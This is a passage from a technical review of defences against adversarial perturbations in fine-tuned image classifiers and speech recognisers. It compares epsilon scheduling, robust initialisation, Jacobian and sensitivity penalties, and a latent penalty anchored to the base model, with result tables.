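| Attacks begin at epoch (T₁) | Full budget from epoch (T₂) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 60.2 | 31.9 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3 | 24.8 |

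Jumping from no perturbation to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the model had learned, and it never recovered. Drawing a random budget each epoch also worked poorly on harder tasks, presumably because large perturbations could still appear early. On Aircraft at ε = 4, Swin reached 30.1% clean accuracy with random budgets and 73.8% with the schedule.

### The advantage of a robust starting model

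Before this work, researchers had largely concluded that adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust starting model. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, a 2024 conference paper by Hua, Gu and colleagues, tested full fine-tuning and five methods that train fewer parameters. None of those five exceeded 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256 at ε = 8 when starting from a non-robust model, even with adversarial training. CLIP did no better than a model pretrained on ImageNet, despite being trained on far more data.

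Hua and colleagues also found that a robust encoder can lose robustness when training starts with a random classifier on top. Their solution, *robust linear initialisation* (RoLI), adversarially trains only the classifier while the encoder is frozen, then uses that classifier as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, this raised average clean accuracy over five datasets from 76.3% to 84.0% and robust accuracy from 40.0% to 46.3%. Much of the gain came from Stanford Dogs, where clean accuracy rose from 65.9% to 91.6%.

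RoLI can't do the same for an ordinary encoder. When Hua and colleagues adversarially trained only the classifier on top of a non-robust encoder, robust accuracy stayed below 5% on both datasets they tried. The classifier has no robust features to use, so the encoder has to change.

Epsilon-Scheduling shows that starting from a robust model is not essential but remains a large advantage. At ε = 4 on Aircraft, an ordinary ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) fine-tuned with the schedule reached 78.4% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy, while a robust ConvNeXt fine-tuned at a fixed ε reached 78.3% and 62.0%. On Caltech-256, the ordinary model's clean accuracy was 4.2 points higher than the robust model's, and its robust accuracy was 5.7 points lower.

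The schedule is also less useful for models that are already robust. On Aircraft, it raised the robust ConvNeXt's clean accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 12.3 points.

### How much clean accuracy robustness really costs

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy for at least two reasons. One is that the model fails to learn the task. This does not make it more robust, because a model that misclassifies most clean images will also misclassify most perturbed ones. At ε = 8, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations and robust accuracy in 28 of them, so in most cases the clean accuracy lost under the fixed budget had brought no gain in robustness.

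The other cause is a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which appears once the model has learned the task. At ε = 4, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations, mostly where it already worked reasonably well. On Dogs, ConvNeXt had 68.9% clean and 31.6% robust accuracy with the fixed budget, compared with 78.4% and 26.3% with the schedule. An organisation would have to decide whether about ten more correct answers per hundred clean images are worth about five fewer per hundred attacked images.

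Gen-AF defends against a weaker attacker, who knows only the public encoder, so it could lose less clean accuracy. The existing results don't show whether it does, because the experiments differ too much. Zhou and colleagues used small ResNet-18 encoders and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, while Ngnawé and colleagues used mostly larger models and full-sized images. Neither group tested its models against the other's type of attack. A fair test would train the same encoder with both methods, then attack each model with per-image perturbations crafted on the base encoder and with a white-box attack.

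Suboptimal transfer may also help explain why standard adversarial fine-tuning lost more clean accuracy than Base-AFT in Nafez and colleagues' speech experiments. Starting with a small perturbation budget might have narrowed that gap. The effect is probably milder in speech because the base recognisers could already transcribe the languages before fine-tuning, whereas an image encoder has to learn its new classes from the beginning. Ngnawé and colleagues leave other kinds of data and parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA to future work.

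## Penalties on a network's sensitivity to its input

A sensitivity penalty trains a model to change its output less when its input changes. It is meant to protect against all small perturbations at once, whereas adversarial training protects mainly against perturbations like those used in training. The simplest penalties need no adversarial examples, so they add little computation to training. Strong attacks later broke most of the protection that early versions seemed to give, but a 2024 version came within five points of state-of-the-art adversarial training on ImageNet.

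### From the latent representation to the output

Many fine-tuned classifiers end in a *linear head*, a matrix W that turns the latent representation h(x) into one score per class, z(x) = Wh(x). These scores are called *logits*. When a perturbation δ shifts the latent representation, the logits obey

$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert W \rVert_2 \, \lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x) \rVert_2$$

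where ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If the head is small and the representation barely moves, the output barely moves either.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, used this idea to bound the extra loss that an attack can cause. For the cross-entropy loss on n images, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon} \ell(x_i+\delta) - \ell(x_i)\Big] \;\le\; 2\,\max_j \lVert W_j \rVert_2 \;\cdot\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}\lVert h(x_i+\delta)-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

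where W_j is the row of W for class j. The last average is the encoder's *adversarial sensitivity score*. It needs no labels, so an organisation can compute it before training a head.

They also proved that the predicted class y cannot change as long as

$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-h(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y} \frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

Suppose there are two classes, the predicted class's logit is 6 higher than the other's, and the difference between their rows of W has length 3. A perturbation must then move the representation by at least 2 to change the label.

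These guarantees are correct but very conservative. Nern and colleagues froze an encoder adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained only a linear head for CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was 70.9% on clean images and 42.2% under attack, but the second guarantee covered only 13.4% of the images, all of which withstood the attack.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder can destroy this stability. Full fine-tuning of the same encoder raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 94.2%, but the sensitivity score rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and robust accuracy fell to 3.9%. With an encoder adversarially pretrained on ImageNet, full fine-tuning gave better robust accuracy than training only the head (38.4% against 15.8%). That encoder was already very sensitive to CIFAR-10 images, with a score of 15.7 compared with 1.27 on ImageNet, so it had little stability to lose. The reason to add a penalty is that ordinary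 fine-tuning does nothing to keep sensitivity low.

### The Jacobian penalty

The most common penalty acts on the Jacobian J(x) of the logits. For a small perturbation, the logits change by about J(x)δ, and the length of that change is at most ‖J(x)‖_F ‖δ‖₂. Here ‖J‖_F is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Training adds its square to the ordinary loss L:

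$$L_{\text{total}} = L(x,y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2, \qquad \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

C is the number of classes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, connected this norm to the smallest perturbation that changes the label. To first order, its length d* satisfies

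$$d^* \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k\neq y}\,\big(z_y(x)-z_k(x)\big)}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F}$$

The bound depends on the ratio of the correct class's lead to the norm, so a smaller norm doesn't always help. Halving every logit would halve both the norm and the lead, and every perturbation that worked before would still work. The ordinary loss discourages this shortcut because it falls as the lead grows.

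Computing the norm exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or a thousand passes for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, avoided this with a random projection. For a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class,

$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\lVert v^{\top}J(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

because the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by C. At each training step, the method draws one v per image, takes its dot product with the logits, and differentiates that single number with respect to the image. It squares the length of the resulting gradient and multiplies by C.

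For example, suppose J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so its squared norm is 10. Choosing v = (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and v = (0, 1) gives 2 × 1 = 2. The two estimates are far apart, but they average to the correct value of 10.

Hoffman and colleagues proved that the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the typical error for one image can therefore be as high as 122%. Averaging over a batch of 100 images with Jacobians of similar size reduces it to about 12%. In their test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one projection per image gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on a small network and about twice as long on a ResNet-18.

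*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already used a random projection of the Jacobian, without losing accuracy, to help networks generalise. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes another version, which draws a random input direction u, computes Ju in a forward pass and averages the squared lengths. This version of the penalty measures how strongly a network responds to a little random noise in its input.

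### Early results

Jakubovitz and Giryes applied their penalty in a short extra phase after ordinary training, so an organisation could use it on an existing network. They used the norm itself instead of its square. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and reported the average length of that perturbation as a share of the image's length.

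| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average DeepFool perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 20.7 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.0 | 22.4 |
| MNIST | Jacobian penalty | 98.4 | 34.2 |
| MNIST | Both | 98.0 | 36.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.8 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 88.9 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian penalty | 89.2 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 88.5 | 6.0 |
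| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 59.6 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 60.7 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Jacobian penalty | 59.2 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 60.4 | 3.3 |

The penalty almost tripled the distance on CIFAR-10 without reducing clean accuracy. But the penalised network still fails at an average perturbation of 3.4%, whereas changing every pixel by 8 levels in an image of medium brightness is a perturbation of about 6%. The adversarial training in this comparison was also weak, since it barely changed the distance on CIFAR-10.

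A stronger penalty helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance to 4.8% and lowered clean accuracy to 86.3%. Raising λ further to 5 reduced both, to 4.6% and 81.5%.

Penalising an earlier layer instead of the logits worked less well. On MNIST, the DeepFool distance was 34.2% with the penalty on the logits, 28.2% with it one layer earlier and 23.2% with it two layers earlier. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that the layers after the penalised one learn to compensate. This could happen with any penalty on internal activations, including TransferBreaker's Latent Jacobian Regularization.

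Hoffman and colleagues applied their penalty throughout training. On MNIST, the average norm fell from 32.9 to 1.1, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 99.0%. On CIFAR-10, the norm fell from 115.1 to 4.0, and clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Their robust accuracy curves show the penalised MNIST network withstanding PGD better than one trained on weak single-step attacks.

However, they found that the penalty could typically only double the distance to the nearest error before clean accuracy dropped noticeably. This gain is small given that the norm shrank about 29-fold, which suggests that much of the reduction came from shrinking the logits.

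They plotted a few MNIST examples in which perturbations crafted on an unprotected network did not fool the penalised one, but they did not measure how often transfer fails.

### A penalty tested on transferred attacks

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, tested a sensitivity penalty directly against transferred perturbations. Their method, J-SIGR, starts from a pretrained network and minimises

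$$L(x,y) \;+\; \lambda_m \sum_{d:\,M_d \le \beta}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_j \lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2$$

with both weights set to 0.5. M_d is the *saliency* of input number d, a measure of how much it matters to the prediction. To compute it, the method adds random noise to the image, takes the gradient of the network's output, and passes that gradient through a small extra layer, trained so that the resulting map looks like a real image. The middle term then penalises only the input numbers with saliency below the threshold β. The network can stay more responsive to the parts of the image that matter, although the Jacobian term still covers every pixel.

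The transfer test used two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with PGD adversarial training and one with J-SIGR. The J-SIGR network kept 78.1% accuracy under perturbations crafted on the PGD-trained network, which kept 76.8% under perturbations crafted on the J-SIGR network. The two defences therefore look about equally good against each other's perturbations, but it is hard to tell how harmful those perturbations were without results for an undefended target. Neither network was fine-tuned from the other, and defending a fine-tuned model against perturbations crafted on its base model could be harder.

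They also used 200 images to test two attacks that query the target. ZOO, which estimates gradients from the target's outputs, succeeded on 49% of images, compared with about 80% against an adversarially trained network. The other attack, which trains a surrogate on those outputs, succeeded on 48.8%, down from 77%.

J-SIGR's white-box results look better still, but the paper reports them inconsistently. In the comparison with other defences, a ResNet-20 has 90.1% clean accuracy and 57.6% under PGD, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for adversarial training. In a later comparison of network sizes, the same network has 57.6% under the weaker FGSM attack and 53.7% under PGD, so 53.7% is probably the correct PGD figure.

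It is also unclear how much of this robustness comes from the penalties. The printed algorithm uses no adversarial examples, but one table caption describes the J-SIGR network as also adversarially trained. The PGD attack took only seven steps, so it is too weak to resolve this question.

### Penalising the change over the whole budget

Training can also penalise the largest change in the logits found within the budget, rather than a derivative. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses this penalty for a defender who trains a robust model, then fine-tunes it whenever a new kind of attack appears. Without a penalty, fine-tuning on the new attack tends to weaken the model against the old ones.

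Let C₁(x) and C₂(x) be the sets of altered images that two attacks may produce from x, and let 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂ be the model's average losses under them. Adapting the result of Nern and colleagues, they proved that, with high probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert_2 + \max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert_2\Big) + D$$

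M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. If neither attack can move the logits far, both losses stay close to the clean loss and therefore close to each other.

The two attacks can be as different as a perturbation crafted on a public base model and a white-box attack on the fine-tuned model. In that case, the bound would limit how much worse the white-box attack could be. Training only on the base model's perturbations controls just one of the two terms, which fits the large gap between transferred and white-box WER for Base-AFT. Dai and colleagues attack the trained model directly in every test.

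Their main penalty, *adversarial ℓ2 regularisation* (ALR), is the average of one of these maxima, found with a single attack step to save time:

$$R_{\text{ALR}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert z(x')-z(x_i)\rVert_2$$

On CIFAR-10, the defender faces four attacks in turn: an ℓ2 attack; StAdv, which bends the image by shifting pixels slightly; an ℓ∞ attack; and ReColor, which alters the colours. The fine-tuning method shown below trains on one known attack per batch, and more often picks attacks that the model currently handles badly. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four attacks, including those it hasn't yet trained on.

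| Latest attack in training | ALR | Clean (%) | ℓ2 (%) | StAdv (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ReColor (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | No | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2 (initial training) | Yes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| StAdv | No | 84.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 13.8 |
| StAdv | Yes | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
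| ℓ∞ | No | 85.1 | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 28.6 |
| ℓ∞ | Yes | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
| ReColor | No | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| ReColor | Yes | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

The penalty lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points in initial training, but after every round of fine-tuning the penalised model is also more accurate on clean images. The penalty helps most against attacks the model has not been trained on, such as StAdv in the first two rows. ALR roughly doubles the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours, and adds about an hour or less to each round of fine-tuning.

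To save time, they also tried replacing the worst perturbation with random noise. This worked in initial training, but it left clean and ℓ∞ accuracy lower than ALR did. Starting from ℓ∞ training, uniform noise raised accuracy against the worst of twelve attacks from 1.3% to 8.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0% and accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 51.0% to 40.6%. With ALR, clean accuracy was 83.2% and ℓ∞ accuracy was 51.5%.

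Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for 144 pairs of old and new attacks. ALR usually improved accuracy against the worse of the two attacks, by up to 8.7 points, but the uniform noise penalty lowered it for many pairs.

Random noise rarely points in the directions an attacker would choose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If noise moves each of them up or down by ε at random, a logit with gradient g typically changes by about ε‖g‖₂. The worst perturbation of the same size changes it by ε‖g‖₁, which is up to √3072 ≈ 55 times as much.

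### Small derivatives and hidden gradients

A Jacobian penalty controls the derivative only at the training images, while an attacker can move anywhere within the budget. The total change in the logits depends on the Jacobian all along the way:

$$z(x+\delta)-z(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

Suppose the correct class's score leads by 2, and this lead stays constant while a pixel brightens by 3 levels, then falls by 1 per level. The derivative at the original image is zero, so the penalty is zero, but the label changes just after 5 levels. Standard PGD might miss this error too, because if it starts exactly at the original image, the gradient is zero and it doesn't move.

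*Gradient masking* occurs when adversarial examples exist but a network's gradients are not useful for finding them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls it one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later fails. A penalty that directly shrinks gradients is an obvious possible cause of gradient masking.

An attacker who has only the base model never uses the fine-tuned model's gradients, so masking those gradients gives little protection against transferred perturbations, as Tramèr and colleagues found. Masking is therefore a less plausible explanation for a good result against strong transferred attacks, such as J-SIGR's 78.1%, than for a good white-box result.

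Liu and colleagues argue that J-SIGR doesn't mask gradients, because accuracy under PGD stops falling once the attack reaches 40 steps or a budget of 0.5. But the plateau at 0.5 could instead be a sign of masking. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label identical images better than by guessing. If accuracy levels off above chance at that budget, PGD is failing to find errors that must exist.

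In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested the plain Jacobian penalty on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. All attacks in the table use ε = 8. CURE is a published defence that penalises curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes around an image.

| Training | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, 20 epochs | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
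| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
| Curvature penalty (CURE) | 77.5 | 40.5 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

At its strongest setting, the Jacobian penalty gives lower clean accuracy than adversarial training and little more than a third of its robust accuracy at the budget tested. Gradient masking doesn't seem to be the reason. PGD reduced accuracy more than an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, and PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced it to zero, as it should.

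The curvature result supports the objection about local derivatives. CURE has the same clean accuracy as the weakest Jacobian penalty but over eight times its accuracy under AutoAttack, though the two networks may differ in other ways. Gomes also measured how far the networks' logits depart from a linear prediction. When the budget doubled from 8 to 16, this error grew about fivefold with the strongest Jacobian penalty, but only by about a third with CURE or adversarial training. The theory in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay, 2019) supports a similar conclusion, since its robustness guarantees require both a small gradient and a small *modulus of continuity*, a limit on how much a function can change over a given distance.

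Gradient penalties have performed much better in more recent work. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) trained a Swin transformer on ordinary ImageNet images with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. The model kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4, compared with 56.1% for state-of-the-art adversarial training, which also started from a pretrained model. It had slightly higher clean accuracy than a model adversarially trained with three-step PGD, and training it took 60% as much computation.

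Part of the study's improvement may come from penalising a more relevant quantity, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Standard adversarial training also penalises this norm, to first order, when the budget limits each pixel. The Frobenius norm also counts changes in the logits that barely affect the loss. But the network, dataset and budget all differ from those in Gomes's tests, and any of them could explain much of the improvement.

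## A latent penalty anchored to the base model in speech recognition

TransferBreaker, the speech defence that includes Base-AFT, also has a sensitivity penalty, which Nafez and colleagues call Latent Jacobian Regularization. It keeps the encoder's latent representation of a perturbed recording close to the one the base model produces for the clean recording.

Adding the penalty to Base-AFT lowered WER under attack from 23.0 to 21.2, averaged over three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese, while average clean WER stayed at 15.2. An organisation concerned only with attacks crafted on the base model would do best to use just Base-AFT and the penalty. The full defence averages about 24 under attack in the same six settings, because its third part, HybridGrad, weakens this protection somewhat to make the defence resist attackers who know about it.

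### What the penalty measures

For a recording x and a training perturbation δ, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{LJ}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here h_t(x + δ) is the encoder output of the model being trained, h_b(x) is the frozen base model's output for the clean recording, and d is the number of activations compared. Training adds 2.5 times this penalty to the transcription losses on the clean and perturbed recordings.

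The anchor h_b(x) should add little computation to training, because the attack on the base model starts from the unmodified recording and its first step already computes the base model's clean representation.

Training runs the two encoders and compares their outputs, without computing the Jacobian of the latent representation that gives the penalty its name. The name comes from the first-order approximation h_t(x + δ) − h_t(x) ≈ J(x)δ, which relates the change in the encoder's output to its Jacobian. The penalty therefore covers sensitivity along only one perturbation per recording, whereas a true Jacobian penalty covers every direction. For example, if the activations depend strongly on the second input number but not on the first, a perturbation to the first alone would not change them, and the penalty would not reflect their sensitivity to the second.

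In Base-AFT models for Polish, recordings whose latent representations moved further under attack tended to have higher character error rates, which motivated the penalty. This pattern is only a correlation. A poor recording might be both easy to shift and hard to transcribe, in which case reducing the shift would not necessarily reduce the errors. Comparing models trained with and without the penalty gives better evidence.

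### Displacement and drift

The approximation describes movement away from h_t(x), but the penalty measures distance from h_b(x). These two clean representations separate as fine-tuning changes the model. To see how this affects the penalty, define

$$\Delta = h_t(x+\delta) - h_t(x), \qquad g = h_t(x) - h_b(x)$$

The *adversarial displacement* Δ is how far the attack moves the fine-tuned model's representation. The *clean drift* g (which here is not a gradient) is how far fine-tuning has moved the representation of the clean recording. Adding them gives h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x), so

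$$d\,L_{\text{LJ}} = \lVert \Delta + g \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 + \lVert g \rVert_2^2 + 2\,\Delta\cdot g$$

For example, suppose the representation has only two activations, with

$$h_b(x) = (1,\,0), \qquad h_t(x) = (1.2,\,0.1), \qquad h_t(x+\delta) = (1.5,\,0.5)$$

The displacement is (0.3, 0.4) and the drift is (0.2, 0.1). The three terms are 0.25 for displacement, 0.05 for drift and 2 × (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.20 for the cross term. They sum to 0.50, and dividing by d = 2 gives a penalty of 0.25.

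The three terms are not separate penalties, because the clean representation h_t(x) appears in all of them and cancels out of their sum. Changing h_t(x) alone would therefore leave the total the same. The penalty limits clean drift only indirectly, through the weights that process both clean and perturbed recordings.

The cross term can also be negative. If the perturbed representation in the example were (1, 0), it would match the anchor and the penalty would be zero, even though the attack had moved the model's representation by (−0.2, −0.1). A zero penalty therefore rules out an effect of the attack on the representation only if there is no clean drift.

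A defender could add a second penalty on ‖g‖², but Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found in *LORE* that setting a limit on clean drift worked better in image encoders. Matching the base model only on clean inputs can increase adversarial transfer by preserving the base model's weaknesses.

### Anchoring the model to itself

An alternative is to use the fine-tuned model's own clean representation as the anchor:

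$$L_{\text{self}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - \mathrm{sg}[h_t(x)]\big\rVert_2^2$$

The *stop-gradient* operator sg treats h_t(x) as a constant in the gradient computation, so gradient descent moves the perturbed representation towards the clean one and not the reverse. In the example, this loss depends only on the displacement and equals 0.25 / 2 = 0.125, half the frozen-anchor penalty.

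The two penalties lead to closely related weight updates. For any fixed anchor c, the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{d}\lVert h_t(x+\delta)-c\rVert_2^2 = \frac{2}{d}\,J_\theta^{\top}\big(h_t(x+\delta)-c\big)$$

where J_θ is the matrix of derivatives of h_t(x + δ) with respect to the weights, not the input. The last bracket is Δ + g for the frozen anchor and Δ for the self-anchor. Subtracting one gradient from the other gives

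$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{LJ}} = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{self}} + \frac{2}{d}\,J_\theta^{\top} g$$

This identity holds exactly for perturbations of any size. At the start of fine-tuning, the two models are identical, so g = 0 and both penalties give the same update. As the model drifts, the frozen anchor adds a pull back towards the base model's representation. In the example, if gradient descent could adjust the activations directly, it would move the perturbed representation along −(0.5, 0.5) with the frozen anchor and −(0.3, 0.4) with the self-anchor.

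### Why a frozen anchor prevents collapse

A penalty on the distance between a trainable encoder's clean and perturbed outputs falls to zero if the encoder produces the same representation for every recording. This trivial solution is called *representation collapse*. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger when two video encoders learn together, and avoids it by freezing one of them.

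A frozen anchor rules out this solution because h_b(x) differs between recordings. If the encoder always outputs the same vector c, its average squared distance from the anchors satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c-h_b(x)\rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_b(x)-\bar h_b\rVert_2^2$$

where the bar denotes the average over recordings. The right-hand side is the total variance of the base model's representations, which is positive, whereas an encoder that reproduced h_b(x) despite the perturbation would have a penalty of zero. *From Observations to States* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, makes a similar argument for a loss based on cosine similarity.

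The stop-gradient makes collapse less likely for the self-anchored penalty too. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that a stop-gradient allows solutions in which different classes stay apart. In TransferBreaker, the transcription losses also discourage collapse, because a recogniser whose encoder ignored the audio would transcribe very badly. Preventing collapse is therefore probably not the frozen anchor's main advantage over the self-anchor.

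### Training with and without the penalty

Nafez and colleagues removed the penalty from the full defence and kept everything else the same. The figures are WERs.

| Language | Model | Clean, no penalty | Clean, penalty | Attacked, no penalty | Attacked, penalty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish | Whisper-medium | 12.8 | 12.0 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
| Polish | wav2vec2-large | 16.4 | 16.8 | 26.5 | 24.8 |
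| Polish | MMS-1B | 10.5 | 10.7 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Portuguese | Whisper-medium | 15.9 | 15.1 | 26.0 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese | wav2vec2-large | 23.3 | 23.9 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Portuguese | MMS-1B | 16.5 | 16.4 | 25.2 | 23.1 |
| Arabic | Whisper-medium | 27.0 | 26.2 | 41.2 | 36.5 |
| Arabic | wav2vec2-large | 26.0 | 26.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Arabic | MMS-1B | 28.4 | 28.5 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| Average | | 19.6 | 19.6 | 31.4 | 28.4 |

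The penalty lowered word error rate (WER) under attack in all nine settings, by 3.0 points on average. The attack raised WER above its clean level by 11.8 points without the penalty and 8.9 points with it, about a quarter less.

Whisper benefits most, with a drop of 4.2 to 4.7 points under attack, compared with 1.7 to 2.3 for wav2vec2. One possible reason is that Whisper tends to produce repeated text under attack, whereas errors in wav2vec2 and MMS-1B stay near the part of the recording that caused them. Avoiding one large shift in the encoder could therefore prevent many more word errors in Whisper.

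WER on clean speech falls by 0.8 points for Whisper in every language, rises by 0.4 to 0.6 points for wav2vec2 and hardly changes for MMS-1B. Differences this small could be due to chance in any one setting, but that is less likely when the pattern holds in all three languages.

Much of the penalty's benefit to Whisper on clean speech may come from offsetting errors that HybridGrad introduces. Adding HybridGrad to Base-AFT raised Whisper's clean WER in Polish from 11.0 to 12.8, and the penalty brought it back down to 12.0. Without HybridGrad, adding the penalty to Base-AFT lowered Whisper's clean WER by only 0.2 points in Polish and left it unchanged in Portuguese. WER under attack still fell in all six settings, by 1.5 to 2.9 points.

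Every model in these comparisons also trained on the transcription loss for perturbed recordings, so the results show what the penalty adds to adversarial training, but not whether it would protect a model by itself. Training a model with only the clean transcription loss and the penalty would test this, which would be useful because the penalty needs no transcripts.

### How strong the penalty should be

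The researchers also varied the penalty's weight in the full defence for Polish. The first row comes from the comparison without the penalty.

| Penalty weight | Whisper-medium, clean | Whisper-medium, attacked | wav2vec2, clean | wav2vec2, attacked |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.8 | 28.4 | 16.4 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 25.5 | 16.5 | 25.2 |
| 2.5 | 12.0 | 24.2 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 17.0 | 24.7 |

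A weight of 1 already provides most of the protection. Raising the weight from 2.5 to 5 lowers WER under attack by only 0.2 points for Whisper and 0.1 for wav2vec2, and it increases clean WER by 0.7 and 0.2 points, respectively.

The scores at a weight of 2.5 match the main Polish results exactly, so the researchers appear to have chosen the weight using the final test recordings. This can make a method look slightly better than it is. It probably matters little here, because the penalty helps about as much in Portuguese and Arabic, and WER under attack changes little between weights of 2.5 and 5.

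### Frozen anchor against self-anchor

To find out how much the choice of anchor matters, Nafez and colleagues trained four recognisers with each version of the penalty.

| Language and model | Condition | No penalty | Self-anchor | Frozen base anchor |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polish, Whisper-medium | Clean | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Polish, Whisper-medium | Attacked | 28.4 | 26.6 | 24.2 |
| Polish, wav2vec2 | Clean | 16.4 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
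| Polish, wav2vec2 | Attacked | 26.5 | 25.9 | 24.8 |
| Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Clean | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Portuguese, Whisper-medium | Attacked | 26.0 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Portuguese, wav2vec2 | Clean | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Portuguese, wav2vec2 | Attacked | 34.5 | 33.8 | 32.7 |

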